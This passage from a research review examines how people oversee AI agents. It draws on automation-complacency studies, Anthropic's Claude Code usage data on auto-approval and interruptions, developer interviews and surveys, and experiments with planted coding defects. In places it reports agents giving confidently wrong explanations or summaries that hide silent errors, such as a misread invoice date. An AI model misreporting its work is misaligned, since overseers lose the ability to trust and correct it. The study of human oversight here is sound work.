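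Trust grew steadily in the group with the correct description, even though those drivers met the system's problems on the road. In the group that had not heard about the problems, trust fell throughout and did not recover. Evidently, a fault damages trust less when users have been told to expect it. The third group began with less trust, but theirs grew too, and the problems they never experienced tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. This suggests that a list of warnings may not keep users alert. An invoice owner who reads that her agent may misread dates, and then sees forty folders with no visible misreading, may have forgotten the warning by the time the paper merchant's invoice arrives.

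### What practice does not cure

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and that simple practice does not remove this complacency. Training helps more if it lets people experience failures of the automation instead of only telling them that failures can happen. Trainees who have experienced failures check the automation's output more often, though still not always enough.

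Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem is more basic than attention. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask the same people to make sure the automation does it properly. They automate the routine parts and leave operators with the unusual cases that they could not work out how to automate. But operators learn to deal with unusual cases by doing the routine work. If they stop doing it, their skill declines, and they become less able to handle those cases than they were before the job was automated.

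Bainbridge pointed out that this loss could go unnoticed in early automated plants because their supervisors had once run the process by hand, experience the next generation would not have. She also concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the most spending on training.

In the experiment with drifting targets and late pumps, participants alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work, and they showed no lasting loss of skill when they took a task back. This is encouraging for arrangements in which people regularly do some of the work themselves. But the experiment did not test the effect of long periods without practice, such as when a bookkeeper has not sorted an invoice for a year.

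### Which findings apply to AI agents

The central finding of the complacency experiments should apply to people who try to monitor an agent while doing something else. Most users delegate a job so that they can do other work, and participants detected fewer problems when they had other work to do. Participants in the flight simulation only had to look at another part of the same screen, and they still missed most of the problems that the computer let through when its performance was steady. The invoice owner has a harder task in one respect, because she has to leave her own work, open the trace and read enough of it to know what the agent is doing.

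Warning those participants that the automation was not completely reliable did not keep them alert, and a notice under the chat box that the agent can make mistakes is unlikely to work better. The green "OK" light stayed on during the faults that participants were there to catch, because it showed only that the automation had found nothing wrong. A tick beside "Renamed 120 files" has the same limitation, since the agent displays it whether or not it read the dates correctly.

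Muir and Moray found that operators kept their distrust within one component, which made sense in a plant with separate pumps. An AI agent reads dates, renames files and writes emails behind a single chat window, so users may treat it as one component. If they do, a clumsy sentence in an email could make them doubt the agent's filing, and good filing could make them trust its emails too much. Experiments on pumps can't show whether this happens.

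The detection rates from these experiments should not be applied to people supervising AI agents, who often have more time to catch a mistake. A fault on the meters disappeared after ten seconds, and a driver whose car leaves its lane may have less time than that. An agent's user can often still find and fix a mistake the next day. Her position resembles a pilot's only for actions she can't undo, and she may have even less time to stop those if the agent acts without asking.

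The kind of mistake also differs. Anyone with a few minutes' training can see that a pointer is away from its usual position, so participants with no other work caught nearly everything just by looking. Undivided attention is likely to help much less with an AI agent, because a silent defect such as the misread date looks like normal work in the trace. The earlier experiments show how much people miss when they aren't looking, but we can't use them to estimate how much an agent's user would gain from closer monitoring.

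Bainbridge's argument concerns operators who had a skill to lose, and it fits some users of agents well. A programmer who delegates all her routine coding may gradually lose the familiarity that lets her recognise a bad change. But many people use agents for work they never learned, as Pu and colleagues' non-technical interviewee did. For them, practice at reading traces would not replace knowledge of the job. They may need checks that a layperson can make, such as comparing the agent's output with the source document.

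Research on decision aids is a closer precedent for reviewing an agent's work after it finishes. These aids recommend a diagnosis or course of action for a person to accept or reject. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss this research under the name "automation bias", alongside complacency. People using an imperfect aid overlook problems it doesn't mention, and they follow wrong recommendations even when other information available to them shows the mistake. Both experts and beginners make these errors, and so do people working in teams. An owner reading her agent's final summary can check the files and has no ten-second limit, but she may still accept the summary without opening any of them.

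## Usage records of deployed agents

Usage records come from people doing their own work with an agent, and they cover far more of that work than an experiment could. But they contain only what users typed and clicked. A programmer who reads every line of a trace and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who has left the desk.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several analyses of records from Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

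### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Anthropic can link an account's Claude Code requests into whole sessions, but in the API data it could see only individual tool calls, such as one file edit, and could not tell which calls belonged to the same job. The findings on how users' habits change with experience therefore all come from Claude Code.

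To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the conversations, for example by how complex the task was, and studied the totals instead of reading the conversations themselves. Anthropic describes its tool for this kind of analysis, originally called Clio, as distilling conversations into "abstracted, understandable topic clusters". However, nobody could check by hand whether Claude had classified customers' transcripts correctly. Counts of simple events, such as interruptions, should depend less on Claude's judgement.

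In the study, Anthropic reports auto-approval as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. A session consists of one or more turns.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users grew. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

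A long run may contain a lot of waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a vendor of software for tracking engineering teams, found that some agents ran for hours because they were waiting for other software or repeating a scheduled check. The study also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, which is almost inevitable given its definitions. It defines a turn as the work between human inputs, and supervision as the share of that time in which the human is active, so a user who silently watched for an hour would count as barely supervising.

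A user hardly has to choose between watching and leaving during a 45-second turn. An average over all turns mostly reflects such short turns, so it is weak evidence of how people treat the rare run that lasts most of an hour.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

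Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that the higher interruption rate may reflect active monitoring by people who have learned when to intervene. If so, experience with agents has a better effect on monitoring than the complacency experiments would suggest, since people in those experiments looked less at a machine that had worked well.

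The figures are evidence of a change in where users step in. They are weaker evidence that experienced users actively monitor agents, because several other things could raise the interruption rate.

Anthropic observed that interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. One possible explanation is the loss of permission prompts, since a user on auto-approve can stop a bad action only by interrupting. This alone could produce the rise if users, whatever their experience, interrupted 1% of turns with prompts and 21% of turns without them. With 20% of turns on auto-approve, the overall interruption rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. With 40%, it would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. A gap as wide as 1% to 21% is probably unrealistic, so the loss of prompts may explain only part of the rise. Anthropic's post does not give separate interruption rates for turns with and without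 prompts, which would show how much.

Longer turns would have a similar effect. Someone who interrupts about once every 15 minutes of agent work will interrupt 5% of turns that last 45 seconds and 9% of turns that last 81 seconds. Users who give the agent longer jobs as they gain experience would therefore interrupt a larger share of turns, even if they were no more watchful per minute.

Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain the rise. In its data, users interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people in other fields may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or differently.

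Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, which a user may notice without reading the trace. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if these shares also hold for them, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

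Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the main result, because it is a different measure for an unusual group of users. But people may intervene less often simply because the agent needs less correction.

When Anthropic analyzed tool calls on its API, Claude judged that a human was involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds.

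### When the agent stops, and when users object

The agent can also hand control back to the user by asking a question. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude's most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

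Such questions let a user steer a run without watching it, provided the agent asks about the right things. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In the invoice example, an agent that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March without considering 3 April won't ask the user which date is correct.

An independent dataset shows the opposite order, with users interrupting the agent more often than it asked for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had chosen to publish their agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because *SWE-chat* appears to count only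 questions that the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary message. The programmers were also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code repository.

Baumann and colleagues also found that after the agent finished a turn, the user's next prompt corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of cases, ten times the interruption rate. The figure is approximate because an AI model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on whether a prompt was an objection in only 79% of test cases. Even so, these programmers evidently corrected the agent much more often between turns than during them. Users objected at a similar rate in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, so a user who delegates all the writing and seldom interrupts may still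 be checking the results. The count leaves out any defects that users missed.

### The people who stay for 750 sessions

The rise in auto-approval does not necessarily show a typical user gradually relaxing, because users with 750 sessions are far from typical. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions by then would take an average of about five a day. People who gave up after a week appear only among the new users.

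This can produce a trend even if nobody changes. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from the discussion site Reddit. Users were about as active at the start as they would ever be, but the less active ones tended to leave early. Average activity therefore rose with the time since a user's first post, because the users who remained were the more active ones.

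The same could happen with auto-approval. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always use it and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed a setting.

Some users must have changed their behavior, because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default and anyone who used auto-approve had switched it on. They may have done so because their trust grew, or because they had never wanted the prompts and only then found the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that the second reason may explain part of the rise.

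Timing also complicates the comparison, because users could reach their 750th session only late in the period, when they had newer versions of the product and its models, while first sessions took place throughout. In a study of Reddit, Barbosa and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing people who joined in the same year, which can reverse the results. Across Reddit as a whole, the average comment became shorter over time, but within each year's group of new users, comments grew longer after an initial drop.

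Later records will be hard to compare with these because the default has changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, with an automated classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. Someone who has never opened the settings will then see few prompts, regardless of how much they trust the agent.

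### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement reports 97%. Neither post gives the period, the number of users or the counting method, so the difference is not evidence that users became more compliant.

The prompts may also have changed in between. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. People who exempt many commands contribute fewer prompts to the average, and the prompts they still see are for a different mix of commands.

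Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests that many users approve requests without reading them. It had a reason to favour that interpretation, because it was explaining why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier. A careful user could produce the same rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 10 and another 20 that she considers unnecessary approves 97%, and so does a careless user who refuses 30 at random and lets nearly all the dangerous ones through.

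To tell them apart, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused. They can plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in a separate experiment, where most of the paid testers approved it. In ordinary use, most requests may well be harmless. Claude classified only 0.8% of actions on the API as irreversible, though that figure covers many products besides Claude Code.

If each turn produced five permission prompts and refusals were independent, a 3% refusal rate would mean that users refused at least one prompt in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so users who switch to auto-approve could step in less often overall, even though they interrupt more.

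Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this to mean that they scrutinise plans more than single commands. The figure suggests that users are willing to reject plans, but they may not be scrutinising them more closely, because a plan combines many choices and users may object to any of them. If a plan contained 16 choices, each with an independent 3% chance of an objection, users would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) even if they examined each choice no more carefully than a command. Users may also reject plans as a convenient way to ask for changes before the agent has done any work.

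The SWE-chat records also suggest that users often step in when an agent presents a finished plan. This step made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of what Baumann and colleagues count as interruptions may therefore be refusals of a plan. If so, approving and interrupting are less distinct than Anthropic's account suggests.

### Who decides what

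Users may also treat plans and commands differently because they want to make some decisions and leave others to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

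Permission prompts mostly concern how the agent carries out a task. A user who has left those choices to the agent will approve nearly every prompt, and may not know enough to do otherwise. The attribution of decisions is limited, though, because if she reads and agrees with the agent's choice but types nothing, the decision will probably count as Claude's.

Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. In novice sessions, a prompt typically led to about five agent actions, compared with about 12 in expert sessions. Lee and Moray's plant operators tended to keep manual control when they were confident in their own ability, whereas these experts gave the agent more to do per instruction. The situations differ because everyone in Anthropic's records had already chosen to use the agent. Knowing the subject may also help users write instructions that the agent can follow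 for longer.

Experts got better results as well. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. This fits Anthropic's view that people can delegate more without giving up control.

However, part of the link may come from how Claude rated expertise. It looked at how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it. Some of these habits are forms of oversight, so the study cannot separate the benefit of knowing the subject from the benefit of checking. The rating also does not measure experience with Claude Code, so a senior engineer with 750 sessions counts as a beginner when she asks her first question about an unfamiliar programming language.

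### Finding two types of user

These averages cannot show whether users divide into those who watch their agents and those who don't. If 40% of sessions run on auto-approve, 40% of users might always use it while the rest never do, or every user might use it for 40% of their sessions.

Counting each person's auto-approve sessions would separate these possibilities. If people with 20 sessions each all had the same 40% chance of using auto-approve in any session, nearly all of them would use it in between 4 and 12 sessions. If there were two fixed types, everyone would use it in either 0 or 20. But even that split would not prove that people have lasting dispositions, because a setting can stay in place until somebody changes it. Some people might never have used auto-approve because they had not found the menu.

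The expertise study covers about 235,000 people but averages only 1.7 sessions per person, too few to reveal personal habits. Baumann and colleagues have more sessions per person, from 589 users, and sorted the sessions by how users behaved. "Expert nitpickers", for example, meticulously correct the agent, while "vague requesters" leave most decisions to it. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions fell into that user's most common category.

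Some of this agreement is automatic, so it is weaker evidence of stable types than it seems. About 22% of the users contributed only one session, which necessarily matches itself. If the average includes them and weights all users equally, the figure for everyone else is about 67%. A user's sessions would also often match by chance, because one category, the expert nitpicker, is more common than the others. And the categories describe how users give instructions and corrections, which may have little to do with whether they watch the agent at work.

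Since Anthropic can link an account's sessions, it could check the first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750. If they were already using auto-approve 40% of the time, the rise came from other people leaving, but if they began at 20%, their own behavior changed. Anthropic could also compare how each person handles risky and trivial jobs over the same few weeks, which would help separate a fixed preference from a response to the stakes. Outside researchers might be able to do this too, since Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three institutions ran their own studies of Claude usage data.

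Even a complete usage history for each person would record settings and clicks rather than attention. Researchers could identify who watches the agent only if they also knew whether the trace was on the screen and whether anyone was reading it. They would need an independent check of the finished work to find out what people who don't watch miss.

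## What users say in interviews and surveys

Usage records show that someone approved a command or stopped a run, but not what they were looking at or why they did it. If researchers ask, the person may mention a deadline or an unreadable trace, reasons that logs don't record, but their answer will depend on what they remember and are willing to admit.

### Four forms of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. It identifies four forms of oversight in their accounts: limits set in advance, joint planning, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards.

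Developers set limits before giving the agent a task. They may list actions it must never take, or keep a file of standing instructions about the project. The interviewees put very different amounts of effort into this. One called his instruction file the most important asset he maintained, another had never changed the default settings, and a third used an agent that a different team had configured.

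In joint planning, the developer and the agent settle on an approach before the agent starts. Developers split the work into small pieces that they can test separately, question the agent about its plan, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and contradict it hours later.

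The other two forms are monitoring and review after the agent has stopped. The interviewees talked about review more than any other form.

The researchers acknowledge that the division into four partly reflects their interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. It is still useful because it shows how much oversight can happen while nobody is watching. For example, after finding one misfiled invoice, the invoice owner could add a standing instruction telling the agent that the paper merchant writes dates with the day first. If the agent follows it, she no longer has to watch for that mistake.

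### Why these developers rarely watched

Most of the developers never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked at the trace only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks they had planned beforehand. An agent usually took between "a few dozen seconds" and a minute to finish a task on production software, close to the 45-second median turn in Anthropic's records. By the time a developer understands what the agent is doing, it has finished, and the developer can review the result instead.

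The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit everyone they interviewed. One heavy user let agents run for 15 to 20 minutes, but he too looked only at the plan and the outcome. He said he didn't care what happened in between.

Another possible reason is that watching gave developers little they could use. Two found correcting an agent mid-run inefficient and unreliable, and one of them would instead stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. If a mistake means starting again, catching it halfway through a one-minute run saves only 30 seconds. The trace could also mislead. One developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and they sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

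Some developers relied on signals that were easier to check, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. These signals can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop or has lost track of its instructions. They would not reveal the misread invoice date, because misreading a date doesn't take the agent any longer.

### Shortcuts in review

The developers also saved effort when they reviewed finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts:

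- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct;
- skimming the output, the change summary or the agent's stated reasons for anything odd;
- trusting the agent on subjects the developer doesn't know.

All four shortcuts can work, but they could also miss the misread date. The agent completed the plan's step "read the dates", so checking its work against the plan may not reveal the error. A test that compares each file's folder with the date the agent extracted will pass, because both are wrong in the same way. One developer skimmed to see whether the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This agent would pass that check, because it said the invoice was from 4 March and filed it under March. An owner who doesn't know how the merchant writes dates would have no reason to object. Another developer gave two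 different agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, but both could wrongly assume that the month comes first.

Whether a developer can rely on test results instead of reading an agent's code depends on the work done on the tests beforehand. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. If those conditions aren't met, the developer has only replaced the problem of checking the code with that of checking the tests.

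The researchers disagreed at first about whether to call these habits risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but concluded that they were imperfect but necessary, since agents produce more than people can examine. The interviews support the claim that people need shortcuts. They can't show how many defects each shortcut lets through, because developers can only describe the defects that somebody eventually found.

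Some developers reviewed everything. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This difference may reflect the type of work more than the developers' characters.

### What more than a hundred practitioners reported

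*Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, followed by a survey that turned their answers into options to choose from. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. They reported overseeing agents in these ways:

| Way of overseeing the agent | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping it | 69.2% |
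| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watching which files it reads | 26.2% |

Respondents could choose several answers, and on average they chose about 2.7 of these six. The 69.2% who interrupt agents (74 people) and the 40.2% who let them run (43 people) overlap. Since there were 107 respondents, at least 10 people reported doing both, and as many as 43 may have.

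The 69.2% figure can also be consistent with how rarely the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied monitored their agents, because it counts people rather than occasions. Someone who stopped an agent once last month and someone who does so every hour could both choose that answer. A user can also interrupt a run without having watched it, for instance after returning from a meeting to find it still going.

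### Reasons for watching more or less

Most respondents (70.1%) said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, which was the most common answer, while 31.8% said they stepped back after the agent had performed reliably several times. Some interviewees also said they reviewed complex tasks more carefully and reviewed work less carefully when they had a deadline. Three interviewees paid less attention to permission requests when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach.

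These reasons fit the threshold model quite well. The importance of the task and the use of a sandbox affect how much loss watching could prevent, a good record affects the estimated chance of a mistake, and a deadline makes each minute of attention harder to spare. However, a sandbox protects only what is outside it. The invoice agent, if restricted to the invoice folder, can still put all of the merchant's invoices in the wrong month.

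In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. People can consult such a record after a problem even if nobody reads it during the run.

More than twice as many respondents named importance or risk as named a good record. This fits the weak link that Patton and Wickens found between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it. But some respondents may have been readier to name risk because checking carefully when it matters sounds more responsible than no longer looking because the agent usually works.

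### Trust, fatigue and haste

A user who approves a request without reading it may trust the agent, be tired of prompts, or have no time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee had become more trusting as the tools matured, another found it exhausting to read and decide on every request, and a third often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

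The three users would respond to different changes. News of a serious mistake should make the trusting user more careful, but the tired user may already suspect that the agent makes mistakes, and she needs fewer prompts. The hurried user will probably read more once the deadline has passed.

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Some may have learned that the requests were harmless, while others may have stopped taking them in. One interviewee described both, saying that the agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring". The survey doesn't show how common each reason is, and the 42.1% figure for skipped reasoning combines time, fatigue and overload in a single answer.

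Time pressure can also change how people check an agent's work without stopping them from checking it. A developer with a three-hour deadline said he would test the generated code before shipping it but wouldn't read any of it. He would notice if the program failed to run, but could miss wrong answers.

People can also rely on an agent while doubting what it tells them. Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Others drew confidence from their employer's safeguards. People who say they trust an agent may mean that they trust the whole arrangement to keep any damage small, rather than that they expect the agent to do the task properly.

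People who know too little to check an agent's work may act as if they trust it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees usually had to trust the agent's use of programming libraries she had never used. Another had shipped a feature in a language he hadn't known a month before. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but he had little knowledge to check it against.

### Shoppers, travellers and first-time users

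Programmers are unusual among agent users because they can read much of what the agent writes and test it. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from agents that operate ordinary websites. They first reviewed nine existing agents and interviewed eight practitioners who worked on user experience or AI. They then ran sessions with 20 employees of a large technology company, including engineers, designers and product managers, all of whom had at least seen or read about such agents.

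In these sessions, a researcher in another room secretly played the agent, moving the cursor around a holiday-rental site or an online shop. This let the team decide what would go wrong. In one of the six tasks, the agent got stuck in a loop, and in another it ran smoothly but chose the wrong option. Other tasks involved spending money or contacting someone.

Participants said that the agent's actions should always be visible on screen, but generally agreed that in real use they would be unlikely to follow everything, because an agent they watched constantly would save them little time or energy. Visibility can still help someone who seldom looks, since they can check the screen when something seems odd. However, one participant said that it gave "a perception" of still having control, a feeling that could persist when nobody is looking.

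If participants turned to other work, they wanted to know how far the agent had got, how long it would take and whether each step had succeeded. When they looked at its reasoning, they wanted to see the choices it had made for them. One participant saw no value in a message saying that the agent was clicking the only button on the page. Participants wanted to be able to stop the agent, take over from it and return to an earlier step, and they wanted it to ask before doing anything irreversible. One was content for the agent to log in and fill in the payment details for a purchase, as long as it stopped before the final click.

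Several participants realised that they would miss errors if they weren't paying full attention, and one said an interrupt button would be "definitely not enough" in that case. They wanted the agent to alert them to problems. It could report that a colour was out of stock, but not a mistake it hadn't noticed, such as the misread invoice date.

People also said that what they wanted depended on the situation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that users move between reviewing and controlling the agent instead of settling into one role. One reason people wanted more involvement was that a task was unfamiliar. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted the agent to go step by step, even though little was at stake. A person can want to see the steps without being able to judge them, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the accounts of developers who trusted agents with unfamiliar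 libraries. The bus-card user was also imagining a future task, while the developers were describing what they had done.

Shome and colleagues studied 31 people with even less experience, none of whom had used an agent before. In an hour-long video call, each participant worked on two of three tasks for up to 20 minutes each, talking through what they were doing. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

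Participants' reactions to the agents' progress reports varied widely. Some ignored pages of them, and one said "I just want the thing done". Others enjoyed following the agent's reasoning but had trouble finding the important steps among paragraphs that all looked alike and went by too fast. Others found the reports irritating or exhausting. At least one person both ignored the reports and found them overwhelming, so some people who seem interested only in results may have tried to follow the work and given up.

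The threshold model also doesn't account for the people who enjoyed the reports, because it treats watching only as effort that may prevent a loss. One participant, who said "I love to see actually the mind working", found watching partly its own reward. Watching can also teach people what an agent can do. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants said that seeing the agent scroll through a list of rentals would show them how many it had considered. People may watch a new agent closely for these reasons and stop once it is no longer new, even if their estimate of its reliability hasn't changed.

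Participants also asked for better controls. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted to limit how long it worked on each prompt. But they didn't always notice when they needed these controls. In Shome and colleagues' sessions, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that the agent couldn't use. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that it had failed, even with an interviewer present.

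The participants also differed in how involved they wanted to be in the same kind of task. Some wanted to shape every slide, while others were happy to let the agent write its own outline. The stakes were fairly similar across sessions, so this is some evidence that the difference came from personal taste. One session can't show whether those tastes last or carry over to other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

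### How far to believe the answers

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said that they read permission requests carefully. The 93% and 97% approval rates in Anthropic's records cast some doubt on this but don't contradict it, since careful users can also approve nearly everything. If half of all prompts went to careful readers who refused 6% of them, and the other half went to people who refused none, the overall approval rate would still be 97%. The survey also covered users of other products.

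A comparison within the survey raises more doubt. When asked about permissions in general, 75 people (70.1%) said they paid close attention, but only 51 said they read requests carefully. At least 24 respondents therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read carefully. They may have meant that they think carefully about which permissions to grant at the outset, or the more general question may have made it easier to give a flattering answer.

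In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Interviewees may discover gaps in their understanding when they have to explain, for example, how an agent decides when to ask permission, while survey respondents only have to choose an option. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

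Admissions of carelessness are easier to believe, because people have less reason to invent them. So the shares who said they approved requests by default (20.6%) and had become less careful (33.6%) are more likely to be too low than too high. Even people who honestly report checking carefully can't say how many mistakes they missed.

These percentages may not apply to users in general, because the survey team recruited volunteers through industry contacts, social media and Reddit, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. The survey also skipped the oversight questions for the eight people who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, some of whom probably watch very little. Even if all eight let their agents run with little monitoring, the share who do so would rise only from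 40.2% to 44.3%.

The interviews covered a narrower range of people. Twelve of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the cost of running agents hardly affected their decisions. Cheng and colleagues recruited within a single company. Shome and colleagues' participants had more varied occupations, but all were in the United States and most used generative AI daily or almost daily. None of these studies followed people who, like the invoice owner, would use an agent for months on office work they can't test automatically.

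Some of the answers may also be out of date. The developers who rarely watched spoke in the summer of 2025. In Anthropic's records, the longest runs nearly doubled in length between that autumn and the following January, so fewer of these developers may now have tasks too short to watch. The later interviews may be dated too, because 12 of those 18 practitioners used Claude Code, where auto mode became the default on several plans just as the interviews were ending.

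## Experiments on whether people catch agents' mistakes

To find out how many of an agent's mistakes people miss, experimenters give participants an agent's work with a planted defect, or a request they ought to refuse, and count how many the participants catch.

### Programming tasks with planted defects

The most detailed of these experiments is in *Looks Fine to Me*. It was based on 12 interviews about everyday use of AI, in which some people said they skipped checks on purpose and others realised only later that they had skipped them. One said that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment focused on programming because interviewees most readily described such lapses there and because researchers can test objectively whether the work is correct.

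The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated themselves as intermediate Python users. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every task, the participant asked the agent to write one small piece of a program, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read or edit the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. Before submitting the code, they had to run automatic checks on it, and it had to pass. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that code could pass without meeting every requirement.

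Each round had three tasks. The agent's code was correct in one, had a silent defect but passed the checks in another, and failed the checks in the third, where a comment pointed to the problem. The order varied between participants, who saw their first-round results before starting the second round.

One task was to work out each member's balance from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Correct code adds up the approved charges, subtracts the refunds and ignores the cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored the refunds too. It still passed the automatic checks because none of them depended on subtracting a refund. To use invented figures, if a member has approved charges of $40 and $25 and a cancelled charge of $10, correct code and defective code both give $65. If another member is charged $40 and refunded in full, her balance should be zero, but the defective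 code gives $40. A participant could find the defect by trying a charge with an equal refund, or by reading the lines that dealt with refunds.

### High confidence in defective work

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes in the same room. The overall rate therefore depends on which defects the study included, and we can't use it as a general estimate of how often people catch agents' mistakes.

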